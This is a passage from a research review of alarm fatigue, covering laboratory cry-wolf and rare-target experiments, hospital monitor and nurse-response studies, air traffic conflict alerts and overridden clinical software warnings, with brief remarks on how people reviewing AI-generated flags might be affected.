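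Checking also took time. At precisions of 50% and below, students who could check completed about 61 orders per block, against 75 for those who could not. Judging by the points, the frequent checks at low precision seem only slightly excessive, though Manzey and colleagues call them "over-checking". The 14 lost orders were worth about 21 points. At 10% precision, catching the four true alarms in a block instead of ignoring them was worth 16 points, so checking everything lost about 5 points overall. At 30% precision, a block contained about 14 true alarms, worth 56 points, so checking was clearly worthwhile.

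Making the check slower had surprisingly little effect. Students had to inspect pressure as well as temperature, which took nearly twice as long. They checked somewhat less often at every level of precision, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

A heavier workload brought the cry-wolf effect back. Manzey and colleagues used the quick check again but added a third task, in which students opened and closed valves in a fixed order to replace coolant. At 10% precision, the students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 70%, they answered most alarms without checking. Checking was still the main response only at 30% and 50%.

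These students rarely ignored alarms at precisions of 30% or higher. Overload alone should have made them ignore more at 90% precision, where they had far more alarms to deal with. They seem to have chosen to drop the alarms least likely to be true, as people would if their time had become more valuable. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested each workload in a separate experiment, so they did not randomly assign students to workloads. The result agrees with earlier work by Bliss and Dunn, who found a stronger cry-wolf effect under high workload when many alarms were false.

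### Slower responses to true alarms

People who check alarms may still respond to the true ones, but later. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) measured this delay in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge went outside its safe range. The main experiment had 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge failed in half of them.

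One group had no alarm. A second had a perfect alarm, which announced all 40 failures and nothing else. A third had an alarm that also announced all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, so its precision was 56%. The last group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told each group with an imperfect alarm which kind of error to expect.

Students whose alarm was often false still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, compared with 96% for students with a perfect alarm. But they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. Students with no alarm took only 0.91 seconds. Counting only missed failures would not have shown this delay.

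The students with many false alarms wrongly reported a failure on 35% of them, or about 11 of 32. They must have been reading the gauge, because otherwise they would have agreed with true and false alarms equally often. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm, even though the alarm never missed a failure.

A delay of about a second hardly matters in a review queue. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) found much longer delays in a more realistic simulation. 39 student pilots flew a drone between targets, searched the ground below and watched gauges for ten system failures. Some had a perfect alert, some had no alert, and others had an alert whose errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes to see when they looked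 at the gauges.

When a failure occurred while a pilot was busy inspecting a target, the results were as follows.

| Alert | Failures detected | Time to first look at gauges | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 19 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.5 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 16 seconds | 23.3 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 4 seconds | 14.8 seconds |

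The looking and response times evidently do not cover exactly the same events, since pilots without an alert appear to respond before they look. Still, the pilots with mostly false alarms were slow to look, and they seem to have studied the gauges for several seconds before responding. At quieter moments, all groups detected every failure, and the pilots with mostly false alarms responded in 3 seconds, less than half the time taken by pilots with no alert. The mostly false alert therefore helped pilots when they had time for it, but when they did not, they did worse than pilots with no alert.

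The alert that erred towards false alarms produced only three in the whole session, which gave the pilots little experience from which to learn distrust. The researchers had told the pilots in advance which way the alert would err, and this warning may have caused most of the effect. With about ten pilots in each group and ten failures per pilot, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

Misses can be worse than false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit traffic experiment, an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both the pilots' accuracy and their performance on the other task. The researchers concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because missed conflicts have serious consequences.

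Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, describe Wickens and Dixon's review of 22 studies, which found that people with an automated aid did worse than people without one when the aid's reliability was below about 70%, with a margin of five points either way. Onnasch and colleagues then tested 65 students with alarms that missed between 6% and 31% of failures. Even the least reliable alarm improved detection, although it demanded more of the students' attention.

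Reliability in the 70% figure can mean the share of all a detector's outputs that are correct, including the cases it leaves unflagged. That share can be high even when most flags are false, so we cannot infer from the figure how precise an AI flag needs to be.

### Doubts about a silent alarm

Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced students' trust in an alarm even when it was silent. The alarm that gave 32 false alarms never missed a failure, so students had no reason to look at the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet during silent periods they steered less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge.

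That group also heard 72 alarms instead of 40, and the interruptions alone may have disturbed their steering. Dixon and colleagues also consider whether students looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, but they judged it more slowly. The eye-tracking data from Wickens and colleagues are strong evidence that the glances occurred. Pilots with a perfect alert spent 5.7% of their looking time on the gauges, while those with mostly false alarms spent 11.3%, nearly as much as the 13% for pilots with no alert. The alert that gave mostly false alarms had also missed one failure, so a little extra caution was reasonable.

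Wiczorek and colleagues ran a stricter test, with 60 students who searched blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3. A red or green cue before each grid indicated whether the digit was there. In one comparison, green cues were correct 90% of the time for both groups, while red cues were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. The students with the less precise red cue gave the green cue no weight. Every trial had a visible cue and the students learnt after each one whether they had been right, so the result is unlikely to be due to people noticing false alarms more easily than misses, which some researchers had suggested is why false alarms damage trust more.

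Manzey and colleagues saw no such spillover. In their experiment without checks, every student whose alarms had a precision of 10%, 30% or 50% let nearly all green-light containers pass. But students who distrusted the green light could act on it only by reworking a container that was at least 86% likely to be good. A slight loss of trust would not have led them to do that, though it would have changed a pilot's glances. A team that reviews AI flags could similarly keep leaving unflagged cases alone while feeling less sure that this was safe.

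### Missing rare problems even after looking

Reviewers can ignore a true alarm or reach it late, but they can also open the case and fail to see the problem. They are more likely to miss it when problems are rare. When only 2% of flags are true, a reviewer is in effect searching for rare targets.

The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which people searched for targets in images somewhat like those from airport baggage scanners. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, although the targets themselves were the same.

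Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment and proposed that many people who missed a rare target had seen it but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Twenty young adults searched for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The other half could not, and their misses rose from 10% when tools appeared in half the images to 19% when they appeared in one in ten and 31% when they appeared in one in fifty. Those who could correct themselves missed 4%, 10% and 10%.

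If so, an undo button would solve much of the problem, and specialists who study each image for a minute should hardly be affected. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that radiologists would be largely unaffected for this reason, noting that they typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Evidence from a working clinic suggests that this conclusion was too optimistic.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The 14 radiologists, with 5 to 30 years of experience, missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session. Half the cases in that session had cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of the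 cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, and the pressures of a clinic may account for some of the gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, which would have narrowed the gap. A cleaner comparison would require either thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory or a clinic where half the patients had cancer.

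Even rarer targets may be harder still to find. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item and found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This matters for AI flags because a queue may contain a reasonable number of true flags overall but very few of any particular kind.

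Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most compared targets that appeared in 2–5% of trials with targets that appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but they did not become reliably worse at distinguishing targets from other objects. The average shift in how much evidence they demanded was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. The true shift was probably somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, a common sign that weaker findings went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons because the publications did not give enough data.

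The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Many case reviewers receive no such feedback, so laboratory results could overstate the problem for them. The statistical evidence for a difference between experiments with and without feedback is fairly weak, as the confidence interval only just excludes zero, but several direct comparisons also support it. In one set of experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells, both novices and experts became more reluctant to report rare cells when they received feedback, and showed no significant shift without it.

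In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broaden a category as examples of it become rarer, including borderline cases they would previously have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees a real threat might therefore start treating milder cases as threats, and the main problem would then be wasted responses.

*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) also found no rare-target effect, since participants did not miss more explosives when these were scarce. However, every search contained at least one explosive, so participants never got used to finding nothing, and missing an explosive was far worse than removing a harmless object.

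### How far the results apply to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were students, but that may not be the biggest problem. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how much rare targets changed their judgement. There is less evidence about whether the two groups differ in deciding to ignore an alarm. The student pilots in the drone simulation had relevant training, but none of the other alarm experiments described here tested people who deal with alarms for a living.

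The stakes are a more serious limitation. In the control-room experiments, missing a bad container was as bad as reworking a good one, so it made sense to ignore alarms below 50% precision. If a miss were a hundred times as bad, the threshold would be about 1%, and it would make sense to answer every alarm that these students ignored. We therefore can't predict what a nurse or plant operator would do from the finding that seven of 12 students ignored nearly all alarms at 10% precision. Personal commitment may matter too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people with more intrinsic motivation were less affected by the rarity of targets.

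Other features of the laboratory make people look more responsive than they would be at work. Manzey and colleagues point out that their students answered an alarm with a few clicks, while a real response often takes a lot of effort. The students' check also told them for certain whether an alarm was true, whereas a security analyst may spend half an hour on an alert and still be unsure. Nobody has established how good a check must be to prevent the cry-wolf effect.

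Participants also usually knew more about their alarms than professionals do. The students in the control room had 100 practice trials with feedback and then saw the monitor's exact error rates. This makes the experiments a good test of how people act on a precision they know, but a poor test of how distrust develops in someone who must estimate precision from scattered experience and may never learn how most cases ended.

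Few experiments test precision as low as that of real systems. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked people to classify simulated security alerts as true or false. In their harder condition, 86% of the alerts were false, so about one in seven was true. In the large security operation mentioned earlier, one in 10,000 was true. The lowest precision in the control-room experiments was one in ten, and we cannot assume that people would keep checking diligently if it were a thousand times lower.

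Finally, these sessions lasted only an hour or two and lacked most features of a workplace. Participants had no colleagues to copy, no backlog from the previous day, no manager who might blame them for a miss and no standing orders on how to respond to alarms. Airline pilots normally have to follow collision-avoidance alarms whether or not they believe them, and many chemical plants have similar rules. Manzey and colleagues recommend such rules where misses are dangerous and operators cannot check alarms, because people who decide for themselves will ignore some of them.

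## Observing responses to alarms in hospitals and air traffic control

Researchers who observe nurses and air traffic controllers on the job see the real stakes and pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. But when someone doesn't respond to an alarm, the researchers often can't tell whether the person failed to notice it or noticed it and rightly ignored it.

### What hospital monitors produce

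For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients in March 2013. This is almost certainly the study behind PSNet's figure of more than 2 million alerts in a month.

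About 85% of these alarms were silent text messages on a screen, such as a note that the heart signal was noisy. The other 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes, plus any that carried from neighbouring beds.

The study's best-known result is that 88.8% of 12,671 alarms were false. These alarms made up only about 3% of the audible ones, and all were of six types that warn of an abnormal heart rhythm. Four nurse scientists compared each alarm with the recorded signals, which included seven views of the heart's electrical activity and often blood pressure or blood oxygen. They called an alarm false if the signals did not show the rhythm it indicated. When pairs of them judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

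| Alarm | Meaning | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Beats start in the lower chambers, at a moderate rate | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Fast run of beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | No beat for three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat | 792 | 67% |
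| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood | 158 | 32% |

One patient set off 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. This patient's heartbeat looked weak in six of the seven views, so the software kept missing beats. But even if every one of those alarms was false, about 80% of the alarms from the other patients were false.

The two alarms for a heart that has stopped pumping were also the most often correct. A nurse who runs to a ventricular fibrillation alarm but finishes another task before checking an alarm for an accelerated ventricular rhythm is therefore prioritizing the alarm that is more likely to be real as well as more urgent.

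Even true alarms often required no treatment. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted at least 30 seconds, and treatment guidelines do not recommend drugs for shorter episodes. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. So about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 320 signalled a lasting emergency. By the threshold formula given earlier, a nurse should answer every such alarm if catching one lasting emergency is worth more than about 320 wasted responses. That seems worthwhile when a life is at stake, unless the wasted responses take the nurse away from other patients who need help.

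Some alarms continued because nobody had adjusted the monitor. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, but the alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour during the patient's six-day stay. A nurse could have raised the limit and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

Checking an alarm could also be harder in the hospital than in the laboratory, where students could find out in eight seconds whether an alarm was real. When a patient brushes their teeth, the signal can look like a dangerous rhythm in six of the seven ECG views. The seventh shows a normal heartbeat, but the bedside screens displayed only two views, so a nurse might have to print the others to find out that the patient was fine.

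### Deaths linked to alarms

The US Food and Drug Administration reported 566 alarm-related patient deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, separately recorded 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*).

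These are counts of incident reports, so they do not measure the effect of fatigue. "Alarm-related" can cover an alarm that staff had switched off, had set wrongly or could not hear, as well as one they had learnt to ignore. We also cannot tell from a count of deaths how many of the patients would have lived if there had been fewer alarms. But hospitals do not report every incident, and Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that the true number may be up to ten times higher. So the number of deaths caused by alarm fatigue could be well below 566 or well above it.

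Individual cases provide more detail about what went wrong. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Habituation would explain the staff's failure to recall the alarms better than distrust would. But they may also have been out of earshot, or reluctant to admit after a death that they had heard anything.

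### Filming how quickly nurses respond

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue but lack evidence of how strong the relationship is. Christopher Bonafide, a doctor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, led two studies that used video to measure this relationship.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues observed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They found that 87% of alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% on the ward were non-actionable. Both figures fall within the 72% to 99% range that *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* gives for earlier studies.

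The researchers timed the response to each alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the patient's room. They grouped these times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the preceding 120 minutes (under 30, 30 to 79, and 80 or more). Response times were longer in each group with more alarms, both in intensive care and on the ward.

We would expect this if non-actionable alarms wear nurses down, but the comparison did not adjust for several other factors at once. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours probably differs from one who sets off ten, and may be restless or have a chronic condition whose alarms the nurse knows to be harmless. The nurse may also have been busier during those two hours. Any of these could slow the response even if the earlier alarms had no effect on the nurse.

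The second study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), did make such adjustments. According to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review, the study covered 551 hours of video, 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

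Bonafide and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates how much each factor affects response time when the others stay the same. The largest difference they found was between types of alarm. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports a response time of 1.2 minutes for alarms that warned of a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. The response time was 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm for the same child had required intervention and 10.7 minutes if none had.

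According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses also responded faster to children on the complex care service and to children without family at the bedside. Nurses with one patient were faster than those with several, and nurses with less than a year's experience were faster than more experienced nurses.

Each additional hour of the shift lengthened the response time by about 15%. This increase compounds, so a response that took 6 minutes early in the shift would take about 14 minutes six hours later. Bonafide and colleagues treated the hour of the shift as a measure of physical and mental fatigue. Nurses may also slow down because, after eight hours with the same children, they know better which alarms to expect from each child.

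After the researchers adjusted for these factors, the number of non-actionable alarms in the preceding 120 minutes no longer predicted response time. The apparent effect of recent exposure in the first study may therefore have come from differences between patients or from nurses' workload. However, the second study did not include intensive care, so the first study's result there has not been checked in the same way. Programmes that reduce alarms test the effect more directly, because they change exposure instead of observing it.

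Bonafide and colleagues suggested that long-term exposure to alarms might matter more than short-term exposure. Nurses in their first year responded faster, which fits this idea, but the researchers did not measure how many alarms each nurse had heard over a career. More experienced nurses may be slower because years of alarms have dulled their attention, or because they have learnt which alarms can wait.

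### Fatigue or sound triage

Bonafide and colleagues filmed a unit where monitors produced about 21 alarms an hour for each child, too many for anyone to answer them all promptly. A nurse with three patients who spent one minute on each alarm would have had no time for anything else, and would have found about one actionable alarm every four hours.

Nurses responded to actionable alarms much sooner than to the rest. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports an average response time of under one minute for these, and infers that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. On this view, the median response time of 10.4 minutes mostly reflects good judgement about what can wait. Nurses could use information such as the type of alarm, the child's illness and whether an earlier alarm had been serious to separate true alarms from false ones, often without going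 to the room. The laboratory students used a cross-check in much the same way.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Even if nurses had answered all 50 actionable alarms in time, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. The researchers also timed responses only when the nurse was outside the room, so the average response time for actionable alarms must come from 50 cases at most. An average can also hide one dangerously late response among many quick ones.

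In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied how nurses responded to alarms in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit where each baby had a private room. Nurses received the most serious alarms on handheld devices wherever they were. Ten infants set off 5,967 of these alarms over 2,369 hours. A camera facing each door took a picture every five seconds. A nurse was typically already in the room for about a third of the alarms. For the rest, a nurse entered within 90 seconds 26% of the time.

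Many of these alarms had stopped before a nurse could have arrived. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the median slow-heartbeat alarm 6 seconds, while nurses who came within 90 seconds took a median of 55 seconds. Nurses were more likely to respond to longer alarms. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a response were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms.

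If the number of alarms determined how nurses responded, the infants with the most alarms should have received the fewest visits. The table gives approximate response rates for four of the ten infants, calculated from Joshi and colleagues' figures.

| Infant | Alarms on camera | Response within 90 seconds when no nurse was in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease and pauses in breathing | 1,573 | 17% |
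| Pauses in breathing | 1,284 | 28% |
| Bloodstream infection (sepsis) | 517 | 48% |
| Pauses in breathing | 75 | 10% |

Of the four infants, the one with the fewest alarms had the lowest response rate and the one with sepsis had the highest. Joshi and colleagues found that nurses generally responded faster to unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses. With only ten infants, we can't rule out some effect of alarm numbers, but the nurses clearly took the infants' condition into account.

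We don't know whether the nurses were right to leave the other alarms, because Joshi and colleagues defined an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse responded to it within 90 seconds. By this definition, a nurse can never ignore a relevant alarm. Wrongly leaving an alarm could be serious, because studies of very premature babies have linked episodes of low oxygen lasting more than a minute to death and disability.

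*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports how nurses explained their responses to alarms. Observers followed nine nurses on a 48-bed children's ward and asked them to think aloud when they noticed an alarm. The nurses noticed 45 alarms while outside the patient's room and did not go in for 30 of them. They usually explained that the alarm had been brief, that they had just checked the child, or that a colleague or relative was there. In three observations, a nurse assumed that a parent would call for help if something was wrong, which is risky if nobody has told the parent what to look for. This assumption may be why the nurses in Philadelphia responded more slowly when family was present.

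The nurses' reasons support the idea of triage but cover only the alarms the nurses mentioned. In the sessions with complete data, the monitors recorded 483 alarms and the observers recorded 175 responses, or 36%. Nobody knows whether the nurses judged the remaining alarms harmless, had stopped noticing them or never heard them. Two nurses said they could not hear one patient's alarm from inside another patient's room, which suggests that some alarms were inaudible. The observers also did not judge whether the alarms were accurate, so a nurse could have given a sensible reason for a wrong decision.

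A study of three Swedish emergency departments suggests that even when busy, staff respond quickly to the most urgent alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms and found that staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. The response time for high-severity alarms rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while for low-severity alarms it rose by one second for about every five.

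The two busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship held at higher volumes, doubling that number would add about one second (9% of the median time) to the response to a high-severity alarm and 25 seconds (about 19%) to the response to a low-severity one. So staff favoured urgent alarms, but the difference is smaller in relative terms. Staff may also confirm an alarm without treating the patient.

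Interviews can show how triage and fatigue arise, but not how often. Zhu and colleagues interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in south-west China in early 2025. Some said that new nurses stop what they are doing for any alarm or, when busy, fail to notice one right beside them. With experience, they learn to recognise each machine's sound and to finish a task first if the alarm is minor. Much of what looks like fatigue to an outsider could be this kind of learning.

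Other accounts are harder to excuse as triage. One nurse described becoming "immune to the alarm sounds", still hearing them but being less alert. Another had seen colleagues switch off blood pressure monitoring to stop the alarms. Unlike ignoring a single alarm, this prevents all later ones, including a true warning that a patient's pressure has collapsed.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that overload is the immediate trigger of alarm fatigue. They chose a theory of mental overload before the interviews and used it to organise the answers, so their conclusion is not independent evidence for that theory.

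Triage and fatigue can occur in the same nurse, and both reduce the total number of responses. A nurse who is triaging well should still answer actionable alarms quickly at the end of a shift and after years in the job, while a fatigued nurse should be slower to answer all alarms, including actionable ones. This difference is hard to test because Bonafide and colleagues recorded only one actionable alarm for every 11 hours of video. At that rate, researchers would need about 5,500 hours of video to collect 500 of them.

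### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in the records of US air traffic controllers and did not find one. Software raises a conflict alert on a controller's radar display when two aircraft seem about to come closer together than the rules allow. The researchers examined radar tracks surrounding 497 of these alerts at five centres that handle aircraft flying between airports. They noted whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long this took and whether the aircraft came too close.

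Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, and the share differed between centres. Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts did not respond to fewer true alerts or respond later, as would be expected if false alerts had taught them to distrust the system. Aircraft at those centres were also no more likely to come too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

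In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched alerts to recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other. Controllers at the en route centres did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts. When controllers at these centres and at airports did respond to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. In a larger sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, none ended in an operational error, the official term for a failure to keep aircraft far enough apart.

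The controllers could follow the aircraft on radar before any alert sounded, and they knew what they had told the pilots to do, information the software lacked. After a controller told a pilot to turn, the pilot and aircraft needed time to respond, and the en route radar updated the aircraft's position only every 12 seconds, so an alert could appear after the controller had solved the problem. In the en route sample, 31% of conflict alerts lasted for only one radar update, which was too short for a controller's response to have ended them.

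Controllers also knew about special arrangements. About half of the aircraft in the en route conflict alerts were in categories such as military flights in reserved airspace or training flights with agreed manoeuvres, and the right response to these alerts was to do nothing. Controllers could check an alert against the picture they already had in mind, which takes much less effort than walking down a hospital corridor to check an alarm.

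Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, which met the software's criteria but gave controllers no useful information. This estimate is consistent with the 47% figure because an alert can correctly predict a conflict that the controller is already resolving. Precision was therefore 53% counting every alert that correctly identified a conflict, but below 20% counting only those that were also useful.

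The comparison of false-alert rates covers only five centres, which may have differed in traffic, staffing and training, so it could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect. The two studies may also share data, since both examined conflict alerts at five en route centres and Wickens commented on the FAA team's analysis. We should not treat them as independent.

Another reason for caution is that a precision of 53% is high compared with that of hospital alarms. If ignoring a true alert could lead to a collision, it makes sense to take every alert seriously even when half are false. West African airspace would be a harder test. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of the 315 conflict alerts recorded there over 11 months to be false.

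A conflict alert is most valuable when the controller has overlooked something. The FAA commissioned its study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts, but the study's sample contained no operational errors. The records therefore mainly show how controllers handled alerts when they understood the traffic well enough on their own. We can learn little from them about whether years of needless alerts would make a controller slower to believe one that contradicted that understanding.

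People who review AI flags often lack the independent view that air traffic controllers have. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases usually learns of a problem from the flag itself, so the controllers' record gives little reason to expect that reviewer to resist the cry-wolf effect. Someone who watches an AI agent work and understands the task is more like a controller, because they may spot a mistake before the agent asks for permission.

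## Records of overridden warnings in medical software and security monitoring

Researchers can film only a few dozen nurses, but software that shows warnings on a screen can log every response for years. A typical entry lists the warning, the person whose screen it appeared on, the button they clicked and sometimes a reason they picked from a list. It doesn't show whether they read the warning or were right to dismiss it.

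*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (60%). Their most common reason was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", followed by "will review chart" and "will discuss with patient". The log records the same override for a doctor who made good use of the alert by measuring again and finding normal pressure as for one who chose that reason just to close the window.

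### How often experts agree with an override

Override rates for drug warnings are usually high. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review that found rates of 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found rates of 46% to 96% in 23 studies. In many of these studies, doctors or pharmacists checked patients' records and judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

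That range is too wide to describe overrides in general, so comparing types of warning within one study is more useful. One of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatients. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Subject of warning | Overridden | Appropriate share of overrides | Wrongly overridden share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
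| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney warnings about equally often. Nearly all the allergy overrides were right, so the main problem was the warnings themselves. Most of the kidney overrides were wrong. Clinicians may have dismissed those warnings without reading them, or read them without understanding the danger.

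Expert judgements vary too. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care in the same three years as the study by Nanji and colleagues, 2009 to 2011, and reports the same 60% override rate for interaction warnings. But its raters judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the Nanji study. The higher figure is surprising because the 496 overrides came from the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, and they might be expected to make more careless decisions. The two teams probably used different criteria or reviewed different mixes of drugs. Raters within a study usually agreed closely, but this only means that they applied their criteria consistently.

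Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for such harm, and all five linked these overrides to more adverse drug events.

A doctor can also be wrong to heed a warning. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of 382 warnings for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. Only 28 of the warnings (7%) were clinically relevant. Doctors had overridden 200 of the 382. Even if the remaining 182 included all 28 relevant warnings, at least 154 of them were irrelevant. If doctors had overridden fewer warnings for these drugs, most of the additional warnings they followed would have been irrelevant.

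Poor warnings and poor attention can also occur together. PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the prescribing doctor to "just ignore the alerts". If most alerts in that hospital were unimportant, the advice would have seemed right nearly every time, and nobody would have had much reason to question it.

### Repeated reminders in New York clinics

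Ancker and colleagues used override records to test why clinicians stop accepting warnings. They studied 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and well under 1% of the drug warnings. A reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders, so the share that led to care may have been lower.

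The researchers compared two explanations. If clinicians were overloaded, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative reminders should have accepted fewer reminders. If they were becoming desensitised, which is much the same as habituation, they should have accepted a new reminder often at first and less often later.

The researchers could not check more than a million reminders by hand, so they treated repetition as a sign that a reminder carried little information. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats, as were nearly a third of the drug warnings.

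Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. For drug warnings, the results for repeats pointed in the same direction but were less certain, because acceptance was already near zero and could hardly fall further.

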